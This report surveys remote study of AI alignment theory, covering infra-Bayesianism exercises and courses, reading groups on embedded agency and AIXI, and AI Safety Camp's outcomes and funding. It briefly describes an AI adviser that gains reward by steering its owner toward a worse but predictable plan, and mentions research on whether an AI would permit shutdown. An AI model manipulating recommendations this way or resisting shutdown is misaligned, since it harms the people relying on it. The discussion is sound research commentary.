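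*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022), the first set of problems, appeared on 1 September 2022. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions, hints and proof sketches as part of a project at SERI, the Stanford group behind the early MATS programme. Viktoria Malyasova and others tested the problems. Garrod also helped make a video series for beginners, which came out three weeks later.

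The exercises lead up to a theorem that connects two ways of describing the same beliefs, as a set of distributions and as a rule that assigns a value to every possible bet. In the coin example, suppose an agent divides a stake of 1 between heads and tails, with a share x on heads, so that it receives x if the coin lands heads and 1 − x if it lands tails. Its expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.4x if heads has a 30% chance and 0.3 + 0.4x if heads has a 70% chance. The agent's worst case is the lower of the two. On a graph, it rises in a straight line from 0.3 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0.3 at x = 1.

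Each straight line is the view of an ordinary Bayesian, and the tent is the view of an agent that takes the worst of them. In the exercises, the reader proves the converse, that any curve that bends downwards like the tent is the minimum of some collection of straight lines. Any rule for valuing bets that is cautious in this sense, and meets a few other conditions, must therefore be worst-case reasoning over some set of beliefs.

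Readers posted solutions in the comments. One worked through most of the sheet, skipping a few parts that seemed repetitive, and was pleased to recognise worst-case reasoning at the end. No public record shows a reader getting that close to finishing in any of the other online attempts. Another offered a much shorter proof of one result. In a third comment, a reader warned that people with no experience of proofs would get stuck or wrongly think they had proved something. There is no sign of the working groups Appel had hoped for. He and his co-authors planned more sheets, but LessWrong's page lists only the first.

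Malyasova is the closest example of someone moving from study to research. She posted an explanation of the theorem on converging Bayesian predictions in April 2022, had tested the exercises by September, and published a piece on fixed points in population games in March 2023. But she was writing about the subject before the exercises came out, so they can't have drawn her to it.

Other people taught themselves and then wrote the introduction they would have liked to read. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, from May 2022, applies the update rule to a single example and finds that beliefs become extremely sensitive to outliers when the agent cares a lot about outcomes that its earlier observations made unlikely. *An elementary introduction to infra bayesianism*, from September 2023, is written at the level of a high-school probability class. After setting it aside for a while, its author posted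 it about 80% finished, with some exercise answers missing. John Wentworth, who had mentored the camp's modularity team, offered $500 in March 2023 for an explanation in terms of game theory and announced a result that May.

These pieces show that scattered people were willing to spend their own time on the theory. But each writer started from the beginning and built little on the others' work. A standing group might have turned several unfinished introductions into a single good one, as the reader who proposed a wiki had hoped.

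### A course with an entrance test

The most organised attempt was a six-week online course that began in the week of 17 March 2025. Its lecturer, Gergely Szucs, has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy for two years. Alex Flint helped to organise it. Each week, participants had an hour's lecture by video call, an hour's discussion and a set of problems that were expected to take about two hours. That makes about 24 hours in total, roughly a sixth of the time a camp team member works.

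The course covered the statistical learning theory that students need before infra-Bayesianism, such as how much data a learner needs before its predictions become reliable. It did not reach infra-Bayesianism itself. Szucs had written a set of questions for a workshop in the summer of 2024, realised that teaching people to answer them all would take a long course, and decided to try out the first part. He and Flint expected students to be as skilled at mathematics as someone with a mathematics degree, but did not expect them to have one.

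Applicants had to submit written solutions to two problems, an easy one and a hard one. Szucs and Flint accepted partial answers and used the results to choose people of similar ability and to set the level of the lectures. Participants paid $200. They got back $25 for each week they attended and the last $50 if they completed the course, so anyone who finished paid nothing. ARIA, a British government research agency, covered the refunds.

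This design addressed the weaknesses of the earlier attempts. The entrance problems kept out people who would have got lost in the first week, the deposit gave participants a reason to keep coming, and the lecturer could tell them what mattered. But the design also shut out people with less mathematics. One reader of the announcement guessed that their level was too low, and another asked which textbooks would take someone from high-school level to understanding the questions.

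Szucs and Flint reported "a very promising number" of applications but gave no figure. They must have counted attendance to work out the refunds, but they have not published how many people they admitted or how many finished. No public list of participants exists to compare with later research. During the application period, Szucs wrote that he had no concrete plans for another round.

In October 2025, Kosoy released recordings of the lectures and homework discussions, along with the notes and problems, for people who want to do research on her programme. The organisers commented under her post that they had no plans to repeat the course but would like to hear from anyone interested. People who failed the entrance test or never took it can use the recordings to study the material, but without the deposit, the deadlines or a lecturer to answer questions, which may have kept participants going.

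### Gelb's introduction

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb's written sequence, starts from a similar point and continues into the theory itself. Its five parts appeared between 1 May and 3 December 2025. The first explains what is wrong with Bayesianism, and the second covers ordinary reinforcement learning. Gelb doesn't introduce sets of distributions until the third, where she keeps to the simple kind used in the coin example. She leaves the more general beliefs, which include a record of what might have happened, for the last part, whereas the 2020 posts introduced them early on.

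In the fourth part, Gelb uses the simple kind to describe an agent that groups many detailed situations into a few coarse ones and allows for uncertainty about what will happen in each. A delivery robot, for example, could treat all busy streets as alike and assume only that crossing one takes between five and ten minutes. If it plans for ten, its schedule will hold on every street where that assumption is true. Gelb also gives a method for calculating the best plan when the task has a fixed end, and reports known limits on how much an agent loses while still learning. The fifth part applies the theory to agents that repeatedly face Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles.

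This is the fullest introduction for someone studying alone, and it answers much of what Demski had asked for in 2022. It is harder to tell whether people use it. The five main posts attracted 13 comments in total on LessWrong, compared with 62 for the post that introduced the theory in 2020. Few people may have read them, or later readers may have had less to ask because the explanation was better.

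### Mentoring and paid research

Most infra-Bayesianism researchers whose route into the field is documented had a mentor. Szucs posted work on quantum logic from a research sprint at SERI MATS in February 2023. He then applied infra-Bayesianism to the interpretation of quantum mechanics before teaching the online course. Kosoy has supervised several MATS scholars, and in October 2024 she published videos of her lectures for the programme.

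Hanna Gabor, one of the four students on Demski's 2025 camp team, had written about bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents in May 2024, so she already knew the field when she joined the project.

In 2026 Kosoy offered to mentor people through the PIBBSS summer fellowship, a programme for researchers moving into AI safety. Applicants needed experience of proving original theorems, so completing the online material was not enough to qualify. She expected most to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. Fellows would study her reading list and video lectures, then write a more rigorous account of one existing idea. The best might get a paid fellowship at CORAL, her research group. The online material has thus become preparation for mentored research.

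There are also few jobs for people who learn infra-Bayesianism this way. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's survey of her research programme, sets out a wide range of open problems, including how an AI could reliably learn what its user values. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Kosoy asked donors to pay for a third researcher at CORAL, but raised nothing. ALTER (2026), the Israeli organisation through which she is paid, reported in mid-2026 that her team had funding until about the end of 2027.

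The clearest example of research from a part-time group is the 2026 paper on infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning that drew on the SPAR team's code. There is no record of whether the team learned the theory from the exercises, the recordings, Gelb's posts or their supervisor. If any of the online material helped them, that would be the best evidence yet that people can learn infra-Bayesianism remotely and then use it.

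## Reading groups on embedded agency, AIXI and alignment in general

Few other theoretical subjects have had their own online exercises or course. People who wanted to study the rest with others could join a general alignment group, where a mathematical paper might follow a forecast or a book review. They could also apply to one of a few smaller groups with a fixed syllabus.

### The AISafety.com group

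Søren Elverlin advertised his weekly online group, now the AISafety.com Reading Group, on LessWrong in January 2017. It had already covered several texts, and he invited readers to a session on 1 February about how quickly superintelligent AI could develop. By September 2025 the group had reached session 327, an average of about three sessions a month. It met weekly in some periods and fortnightly in others.

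Sessions begin with small talk and introductions. Elverlin then summarises the text for 20 to 30 minutes, the members discuss it, and they choose something to read for next time. In the early years he told newcomers that they could come without having read the text, because he would present it and publish his slides beforehand. The group puts the presentations on YouTube.

Authors sometimes came to discuss their own work. Guests included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency*, as well as Vanessa Kosoy, Rohin Shah, Stuart Armstrong and Paul Christiano. Someone studying alone in a city with no other alignment researchers could therefore question them.

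Meeting an author did not always resolve the group's questions. Eric Drexler, who had argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services instead of one agent, took questions from the group but asked it not to publish a recording. A participant later wrote up some of his answers from memory. Elverlin asked about an essay arguing that AI systems built as tools will tend to become agents, and treated the difference between tools and agents as one between distributed and centralised systems. Drexler replied that these were separate distinctions, then talked about centralisation. The participant thought Drexler and Elverlin had misunderstood each other and that nobody had answered the original question.

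The group has published no attendance figures. The closest thing to a record of engagement in an open group is the comment counts from an older one, which MIRI ran in 2014 and 2015 on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its "meetings" took place only in writing, as weekly LessWrong posts on about half a chapter each, according to the announcement, *Superintelligence reading group*. LessWrong's *Reading Group* page shows 233 comments under the first post, 114 under the fifth, 50 under the eleventh and 21 under the twenty-seventh.

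That is a fall of about 90%. Comments are a poor measure of attendance, since some people read without commenting and a few talkative members can write dozens. The first post of a series also attracts people who only want to look. Still, you would expect a steep decline when people can join without applying and leave without consequence.

Elverlin's group lasted far longer, and in its ninth year it still attracted people willing to prepare. For *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, he and Petr Kašpárek jointly presented a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Kašpárek had written a critique of the chapter. The two had worked hard to understand each other but still disagreed about the conclusion.

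It is unclear whether the group still meets. Session 328 is the latest with a public record, and in August 2026 the group's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AISafety.com Reading Group*, listed no upcoming events. But the page still listed Skype as the way to join, which the group had stopped using by 2025, so nobody seems to have updated it for years. The group does most of its organising on the chat service Discord.

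A group that relies on one host to summarise every text is vulnerable if he gets tired or busy. The *AI Safety Evals Reading Group*, a weekly online group about testing AI models, asks volunteers to present papers instead. It was still active in autumn 2026, and its schedule included an author presenting his own paper on 27 October. A theory group might struggle to find a new presenter each week, because agent foundations is much less popular than evals.

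Open groups can also become too large for meaningful discussion. The AI Safety Reading Group, a fortnightly online group listed on Meetup, keeps a waitlist for this reason.

### Embedded agency as one week's reading

No online group devoted to the *Embedded Agency* essays has left a public record. The first 15 posts on LessWrong's reading groups page include eight from the *Superintelligence* group but none about embedded agency. People may have studied the essays in private calls or local groups without announcing it.

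Some people met the subject in a broader course. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, assigned "Embedded Agents", the opening essay, in *Unit 8* of a 2023 course, which covered agent foundations. The unit also included an introduction to AIXI and pieces on decision theory, reasoning about unproved mathematics, causal diagrams, side effects and cooperation. Adam Shimi's guide to infra-Bayesianism was optional. The unit allowed 1 hour 40 minutes for the seven assigned pieces, about 14 minutes each. That is enough time for a student to learn what the problems are and decide whether to read more, but hardly enough to learn to work on them.

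University groups touched on the same material. For a Zoom call announced in the email *AI Alignment Reading Group Meeting*, a group at Oregon State University chose a short post on how cooperative agents with different goals should divide influence over a joint decision. Another email on the university's mailing lists quoted John Wentworth's introduction to selection theorems, the research programme behind the camp's modularity project. Neither email records who came or what they did afterwards.

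### Groups that chose their members

Rubi Hudson, a doctoral student in economics, started a more demanding group in September 2022 while working on alignment at SERI MATS. It covered mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people with different interests and private information still reach a good outcome. Hudson thought mechanism design could help with AI, but believed that few researchers knew both fields and few problems were ready for them to work on.

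Applicants sent a CV and committed to about eight hours a week for twelve weeks. Most of that was reading, followed by a 90-minute discussion. Hudson planned for one group of five to eight people and warned that anyone who repeatedly skipped or skimmed the papers would have to leave. Applicants could test their readiness on a short mathematical paper about whether an AI would let people switch it off. Those who expected to understand it within an hour could probably follow the rest.

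After the announcement reached him, Caspar Oesterheld, a member of the camp's Newcomblike team, suggested *Decision Scoring Rules*, which he had written with Vincent Conitzer. Hudson added it to the reading list. The paper deals with an AI that both forecasts results and recommends actions.

Rewarding an AI adviser for accurate forecasts can encourage it to make the world predictable instead of good. Suppose it can recommend plan A, which is certain to earn 4, or plan B, which is equally likely to earn 0 or 10. The owner would prefer B, which earns 5 on average, but the adviser gets more reward by recommending A because it can forecast the result exactly.

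Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution amounts to selling the adviser shares in the project. The price rises with each share and does not depend on the plan. The adviser buys until the price reaches what it expects the project to earn, so it stops at 4 under plan A and at 5 under plan B. The stopping price reveals the adviser's forecast, and the adviser recommends B because it makes more profit under B. They also proved that no scheme of this kind can give the adviser a strict incentive to report anything except the expected value, so the owner could not use one to learn that B has a 50% chance of earning nothing.

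After finishing its twelve weeks, the group met about once a month, and anyone could sign up. By October 2024 it had added about eleven more sessions to its reading list, and it later renamed itself Principled Agents. It's unclear from this how many of the original members stayed.

From the start, Hudson wanted the group to move from reading to research. In *Mechanism Design for AI Safety*, Hudson (2023) invited about ten people to a three-day retreat in Miami in March to write a research agenda, with travel funding available. Most members of the reading group were doctoral students or postdocs, and Hudson expected most people at the retreat to be as well. Like the camp's founders, Hudson was content for people to study remotely but wanted them to meet in person to produce something new. The agenda may never have been finished, since the public reading list, last updated 19 months after the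 retreat, still describes it as a plan.

"Key Phenomena in AI Risk" was less demanding and aimed at a wider range of people. PIBBSS, the fellowship programme for researchers moving into AI safety, first ran it in July and August 2023 for people from fields such as philosophy, biology and cognitive science. A researcher known as TJ wrote the syllabus, with contributions from Sahil Kulshrestha, who later co-led the camp's Autostructures project. The syllabus covered why a system that pursues goals may be hard to direct or supervise, and why many systems with conflicting goals could still together push the world in a harmful direction.

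PIBBSS selected people partly on "how much they would counterfactually benefit", according to *Announcing “Key Phenomena in AI Risk” (facilitated reading group)* (2023). This criterion is unusual and sensible, because choosing the most committed applicants tends to select people who would have carried on anyway. But PIBBSS could judge this only from each applicant's CV, statement of motivation and description of their experience. To check its judgments, it would have had to follow up both the people it accepted and similar people it turned down.

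The first round was a trial, and PIBBSS decided to repeat it. *Announcing new round of “Key Phenomena in AI Risk” Reading* (2023) describes a new round with more focused readings, extra technical material and a final week for reflection, all in response to feedback. PIBBSS planned six groups of four to eight people, each including a facilitator, which left room for 18 to 42 participants. PIBBSS did not announce how many finished.

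An online philosophy group that took applications until 15 July 2026 uses much the same design. Participants meet for eight weeks to discuss topics such as consciousness, agency, control and what a good future would be like. The organisers deliberately chose readings with conflicting views, and most weeks include an optional session with a researcher, sometimes as a debate. Unlike Elverlin's early sessions, the main discussion has no opening summary, so everyone needs to have done the reading.

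| Group | Admission | Length | Time per week | People in each discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.com, from 2017 | Open | No fixed end | No minimum | Not published |
| Mechanism design, 2022 | Application and promise of time | 12 weeks, then monthly | About 8 hours | 5–8 |
| Key Phenomena, second round, 2023–24 | Application | 8 weeks | At least 3.5 hours | 4–8 |
| Philosophy, 2026 | Application | 8 weeks | Up to about 4.5 hours | 6–7 and a facilitator |

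The organisers of the selected groups planned about 96 hours over the whole programme for mechanism design, at least 28 for Key Phenomena and up to 36 for philosophy, compared with 140 for a member of a recent camp team. A group with a fixed end date is easier to commit to but has to recruit again for every round, while an open group can take newcomers in any week.

### How AIXI decides

AIXI was one of the seven topics in BlueDot's unit, and it later became the subject of a reading group of its own. At each step AIXI chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give its decision rule, which in simpler notation is

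next action = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × w(percepts | actions).

Each max picks the best action at one step, and each Σ adds up the percepts that could follow it. The rewards r run from the present step, t, to the last one, m. The weight w comes from programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce percepts as output:

w(percepts | actions) = Σₚ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program p that would produce exactly those percepts in response to those actions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. The agent discards programs that contradict what it has already seen, then works backwards from the last step to find the plan with the highest expected total reward.

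Suppose only two programs still fit, one 3 bits long and one 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Pressing a left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. Pressing a right button gives a reward of 0 under the short program and 4 under the long one.

| Moves remaining | Best total if it starts with left | Best total if it starts with right |
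|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 |

AIXI presses the left button when it has one move remaining, but tries the right button first when it has two. If the right button gives a reward of 4, AIXI presses it again and earns 8 in total. Otherwise, it presses the left button and earns 1. Its average total reward is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4. AIXI therefore experiments when the information is worth more than the reward it gives up, without a separate rule for exploration.

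No computer can run AIXI exactly, because its real definition includes infinitely many programs and no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce its next output. LessWrong's *AIXI* page compares it to the perfect rolling sphere in physics problems, which is unrealistic but helps people understand more complicated cases. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as an upper limit on machine intelligence but acknowledges a significant gap between the theory and current AI.

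### Why AIXI is outside its world

AIXI's programs describe how the world responds to its actions, but none describes the calculation that chooses those actions. Every max in the formula assumes that AIXI will still be there at a later step and will again choose the best option. If a robot running AIXI could short-circuit its own processor, it could predict that its rewards would stop afterwards, but not that the damage would make it start choosing badly.

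AIXI also cannot fully model another agent like itself, because none of the computable worlds it considers can contain one. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, neither has a correct hypothesis about its opponent, so the usual guarantee that AIXI will learn to predict its world does not apply.

In the most direct fix, which Wyeth and Hutter called joint AIXI, the agent predicts its own actions by the same method it uses to predict its observations. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but few had analysed it. Wyeth and Hutter tested it in a world where each percept repeats the last action, a pattern a person would soon notice. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of the pattern, however many examples it sees.

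This happens because the agent models its actions and percepts together, so a sufficiently awkward series of actions also spoils its predictions of the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter also showed that rescaling the agent's raw probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem for every world without randomness. The raw probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output.

The failure is less damaging than it sounds because an adversary has to choose the actions, and the harmful sequence is uncomputable. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence itself, or whether the correction works in worlds with randomness. Wyeth and Hutter preferred reflective AIXI, an earlier design by MIRI researchers that can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computation, so it doesn't explain how an agent smaller than its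 world should reason.

### The textbook group and AIXI Labs

Hutter had more applicants than he could supervise and wanted researchers to meet more often between conferences. On 28 July 2025, two days before a free symposium in London and online, *AIT&ML Community Hub* (Hutter, 2025) announced a website for people working on AIXI and related theory. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student Hutter advises, built most of the site. His 13 August post, *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)*, invited AI safety and agent foundations researchers to join. A reader asked why the group needed its own site, and the reply was that most of the wider research community did not come from LessWrong's circle.

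The same post announced that Boumediene Hamzi, one of the symposium's organisers, would run a reading group on *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a 500-page textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt. The post didn't give a meeting time, and there is no public record of how many people joined or how much of the book they read.

A group reading a mathematical textbook can work through calculations as well as discuss the ideas. In the button example, someone who has only talked about AIXI might agree that it favours simple explanations and conclude that it would always press left, since left gives a higher average reward at each press. Working out the two-move case takes a few minutes and shows that this is wrong. Discussion is more useful for questions that a calculation cannot settle, such as whether AIXI is a good model of the AI systems people are building.

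That question became more practical on 22 July 2026, when Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar announced AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit. It aims to prove results about the risks of AIXI-like agents and possible safeguards, then test those results on agents built from language models. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

Wyeth had acknowledged in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that agent foundations researchers often use AIXI as an example of what to avoid, and that his own career might bias him in its favour. A commenter on the new organisation's announcement objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because it maximises reward, whereas developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want. The commenter accepted that theorists could define a series of agents that come ever closer to AIXI, but saw little reason to think ordinary training would produce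 them. AIXI Labs agrees that its claim about this needs more rigorous support, and lists as an open question how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves.

All three founders of AIXI Labs appear in the hub's launch post from eleven months earlier, so the organisation grew out of the same community. But Wyeth and Hutter had published together before the hub existed, and nothing connects the textbook group to the founding of AIXI Labs. The organisation has named two research fellows and two PIBBSS fellows working with it, but has not said whether any of them came through the hub.

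The symposium offers a little more evidence that these scattered groups were coming into contact. Hamzi, Hutter and Kamaludin Dingle organised the 2025 meeting. Ebtekar and Wyeth joined them in organising the next one, due to take place in Oxford on 27–29 July 2026. Hamzi (2026) explained in *3rd Symposium on Machine Learning and Algorithmic Information Theory* that it would have a new emphasis on AI safety, with embedded agency among the topics. Under the LessWrong announcement, *Third Symposium on AIT & ML*, someone running a SPAR project on infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning wrote that team members in Europe wanted to attend and might give a talk. This was probably the team behind Project-Newcomb.

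## What the camp cost and where its participants went

Few reading groups have published records of who attended, let alone of what their members did afterwards. AI Safety Camp's organisers paid a consultancy, Arb Research, to find out how many people the camp had brought into the field. Arb published its assessment on 23 January 2024, the day before the organisers warned that the current camp might be the last.

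### How many people changed course

Arb surveyed participants from every edition, and 24 of them, about 10%, replied. It also looked up 101 people from the 4th to 6th editions, which were held online, and compared what they had published before and after the camp. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something since, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

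In the survey, four people said the camp was pivotal to their starting alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, so Arb also calculated a cautious rate of 1.6% (4 out of 249), which assumes that nobody who didn't respond had changed course. Arb's final estimate was 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

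The main weakness is that Arb had no comparison group. People who applied to the camp in 2021 were already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight would probably have published anyway. Even the 1.6% depends on four people being right about what they would have done otherwise. The organisers could get better evidence by following applicants who only just missed a place. They have plenty of rejected applicants to choose from, since leads in the 10th edition invited fewer than half of applicants.

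Arb's method is also a poor fit for theory projects. The best result a theory team could hope for is that someone spends years on the question the team started with, but the method leaves this out because it excludes work that grew out of the camp project. It also favours formal publications, whereas theorists in this field often publish on forums. Arb found that 67 of the 101 had written something about AI, including forum posts, but only 48 had a publication.

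It did not separate theory from other projects. Doing so would hardly have helped, because the main theory teams in those three editions, on goal-directedness and modularity, had only seven members between them. At a rate of 7.9%, the expected number of them who changed course is about 0.5.

Arb did not judge the quality of anyone's research because it thought this was too difficult. Critics objected that a few people produce most of the value in research, so counting researchers is a poor way to measure a programme's worth. Linsefors agreed that this mattered. She said the camp had some very successful alumni, but she was less certain how successful they would have been without it.

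Arb also disclosed conflicts of interest. The organisers paid for the assessment and could comment on it before publication. Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp, and Yagudin co-wrote the assessment. Leech was one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment presents him as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Without his reply, the cautious figure falls from 1.6% to about 1.2%.

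The lead author, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp. He was surprised to find several people whose paths the camp had changed, because he had expected almost none. Ellen accepted that paid evaluators rarely criticise their clients and that readers should allow for this.

### The price of a new researcher

To estimate the cost of each new researcher, Arb divided the camp's annual budget by the number of people who changed course. It assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of between $60,000 and $300,000. The table also shows the results for the two rates Arb measured but did not use here.

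| Share who become researchers because of the camp | Cost of each on $60,000 a year | Cost of each on $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (survey, cautious figure) | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% (publication records) | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |

Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 combines the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high one. Arb had no evidence that a better-funded camp converts more people, which would justify this pairing. All four combinations of Arb's budgets and rates give a range of $6,000 to $60,000. When Arb compared the camp with other uses of the money, it put the cost at about $40,000, above its headline range.

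AI Safety Camp estimated that a basic edition would cost $58,000, which would pay two organisers $7,000 a month each for four months and cover $2,000 of software. A fuller version would cost $313,000. Most of the difference is the $185,000 it includes for stipends.

In *We don't want to post again* (January 2025), Remmelt Ellen asked for money for the camp's 11th edition. A reader, John Salter, asked whether stipends might account for over 80% of the cost but under 20% of the benefit. Linsefors put them at 76% of the cost of a fully funded camp and agreed that they provided not much more than 20% of the value. By those figures, the left-hand column is the fairer guide to what the camp needs to spend. Salter also asked what participants would have been doing otherwise, but Linsefors answered only the question about stipends.

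Chris Leong, who led a 2025 project on AI advisers, said his stipend had eased his worries about money and let him concentrate on the work. He also said weekly meetings had made him finish tasks he would otherwise have put off.

The camp is cheap partly because participants contribute their time, which none of these costs include. At the 11th edition's minimum of 140 hours each, 100 people would put in 14,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. At $60,000 a year, Arb's figure for a junior independent researcher, that time would be worth about $480,000, more than even the larger budget. However, much of it goes on learning, and many participants might otherwise have spent it on something unpaid.

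Arb compared its estimate with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that has supported the camp. The fund paid people training for AI safety work an average of $53,000 a year, and established researchers about $80,000. The comparison is limited because a grant to a researcher pays for a year of research, while the camp produces a beginner who will soon need a salary.

In a discussion of the assessment, Holton tried to allow for this by estimating years of research per dollar. He began with ten years of work for each $30,000, or 333 years per $1 million. A reader pointed out that the method he had borrowed discounts future work by 20% a year, which reduces ten years to about 4.5. Holton applied the discount and assumed that only half of the recruits would become scientists, which lowered his estimate to 75 years per $1 million. He noted that a three-year delay before people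 began work would halve it again.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact, whose later course included a unit on agent foundations, followed up people who took its introductory alignment course in 2022. It had offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. BlueDot used application forms, online profiles and a January 2024 survey to compare what people were doing before and after the course.

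Of the 342 people, 18 worked on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them. Two years later, 123 did so roughly full-time. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said they wanted such a career, and BlueDot claimed only to have helped them start sooner or do better work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in one, and BlueDot believed most of them would not be in the field without the course.

| | AI Safety Camp, 4th–6th editions | BlueDot, 2022 |
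|---|---|---|
| Who did the counting | A consultancy the organisers paid | BlueDot |
| Whom they counted | 101 participants | 342 people offered a place |
| What counted as success | A first publication unrelated to the camp project | Working roughly full-time on AI safety |
| People who met that test afterwards but not before | 21 (21%) | 105 (31%) |
| People the programme may have redirected | 8 (7.9%) | Most of 20 (up to 5.8%) |

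If the course redirected all 20, it spent about £7,500 on each, which is within the range of Arb's estimates. The similarity means little, because the two organisations measured different things, and a publication can be harder or easier to achieve than a job, depending on the role. BlueDot also knew little about who attended in 2022, so some of the people it counted as successes may have missed much of the course. Neither organisation had a comparison group. BlueDot did not separate theorists from other participants either.

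The two programmes may also have counted some of the same people. One AISC participant described starting in alignment at the camp while taking BlueDot's course, and then attending MATS, the full-time mentoring programme. All three could reasonably claim to have helped, but adding up their successes would count this person three times.

### Disputes over funding

Ellen said the camp got by on little money in some years and suddenly received a large grant in others. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on the camp lists $600,000 in grants by July 2022, including $290,000 from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded the money back. One of the three staff had to leave. Ellen and Linsefors ran the 9th edition as volunteers, with 159 participants, the most so far, according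 to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

Oliver Habryka assessed a planned edition for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against funding it. He thought the fund's earlier grants to the camp had been good. But under the new format the camp depended on its project leads, and he found most of them and their projects much weaker than in previous years. He had considered funding only the few teams he liked.

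Linsefors replied that people in AI safety usually dislike most of what others in the field are doing. She attributed both the projects Habryka liked and the ones he didn't to the camp's openness. The fall in quality is hard to see among the later theory leads, since Jobst Heitzig, Alex Altair and Abram Demski were all experienced researchers. But Habryka was judging an earlier list, and theory was only a small part of the camp.

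The organisers did not seek a regular grant from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety, because they thought none of its programmes suited the camp. They did ask it in early 2023 to replace the frozen FTX money, but without success. Ellen admitted that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had probably not helped.

Critics also compared the camp with MATS, which was more selective and had better-known mentors. Linsefors answered that MATS could take only a small share of the people worth training, and that some camp participants later went there. The camp was also open to people who could not leave a job or a degree. One former participant guessed that MATS did more for each person but cost about 50 times as much.

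Thomas Kwa, whose theorem the 2023 soft-optimisation team had cited, made the only direct comparison involving a theory team. He estimated that the team's report had taken 24 weeks of full-time work. His own post, which he thought was slightly better, had taken nine weeks, though he had no training in probability theory. A team member replied that the report had taken 12 to 15 weeks, much of which the team had spent learning the subject. Even by the lower estimate, the team took longer than Kwa, as would be expected of beginners working ten hours a week. This is a poor result for a research project, though a reasonable one if the purpose was training.

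The appeal for the 10th edition succeeded. According to AI Safety Camp, donors gave $65,500 through the funding site Manifund and $7,500 privately, and advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $30,000. The total was $103,000, or about $550 for each participant and lead. At Arb's conversion rate of 5–10%, each new researcher would have cost between $5,500 and $11,000.

The argument resumed a year later, when the organisers were raising money for the 11th edition, and was now largely about Ellen. Habryka thought it was reasonable to want to stop AI, but that Ellen's arguments made no sense and that Ellen made false statements with great confidence. He said he would otherwise have considered filling the funding gap himself. He had also heard several people hesitate about the camp because of Ellen. Linsefors replied that Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected, and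 that organisers had little influence on a project once it began. Doubts about Ellen may have kept some people away, but applications to join teams had just risen by about two thirds, so the camp was still growing.

Many of the donors judged the camp by its reputation. Austin Chen of Manifund gave a small amount. He said he was relying mostly on what he had read online and did not understand why larger funders were staying away. Lucius Bushnaq, who had joined the modularity team in 2022 and given €5,000 to the previous appeal, donated again. He thought Ellen was wrong about AGI but the camp's record was very good.

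Even Ellen thought that record was uneven, and he considered the 3rd and 4th editions the worst because he was exhausted during one and had to move the other online in a hurry. Yet those editions produced the wireheading paper and the goal-directedness posts, so a badly run camp could still have a good theory team.

### Paying for 2026 and 2027

For the 11th edition, the organisers offered donors four versions of the camp to fund. With $15,000, they would support ten projects informally. With $40,000, plus $21,000 left over from earlier camps, they could pay two organisers $30,500 each and run 25 projects. With $70,000, they could hire a third organiser, and with $300,000, they could also pay stipends. The edition went ahead with two organisers and 27 public projects, close to the $40,000 version.

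A commenter on AI Safety Camp's appeal suggested letting donors support only certain kinds of project, since many would fund technical research but not campaigning, or the reverse. Ellen was reluctant because organisers spent more than half their time on communication and logistics for everyone, and he feared that separate funds would cause conflict.

Before the 11th edition began, the organisers changed their minds. In a new appeal, AI Safety Camp let donors who gave at least $5,000 choose an area to fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match up to $110,000 in donations. By the time the appeal had raised $20,000, two donors had given $15,000 for projects to stop or pause AI, and another had given $5,000 for general use. Nobody had reserved money for theory or any other research. The matching money was for low-income participants, team expenses and a $10,000 increase in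 salaries.

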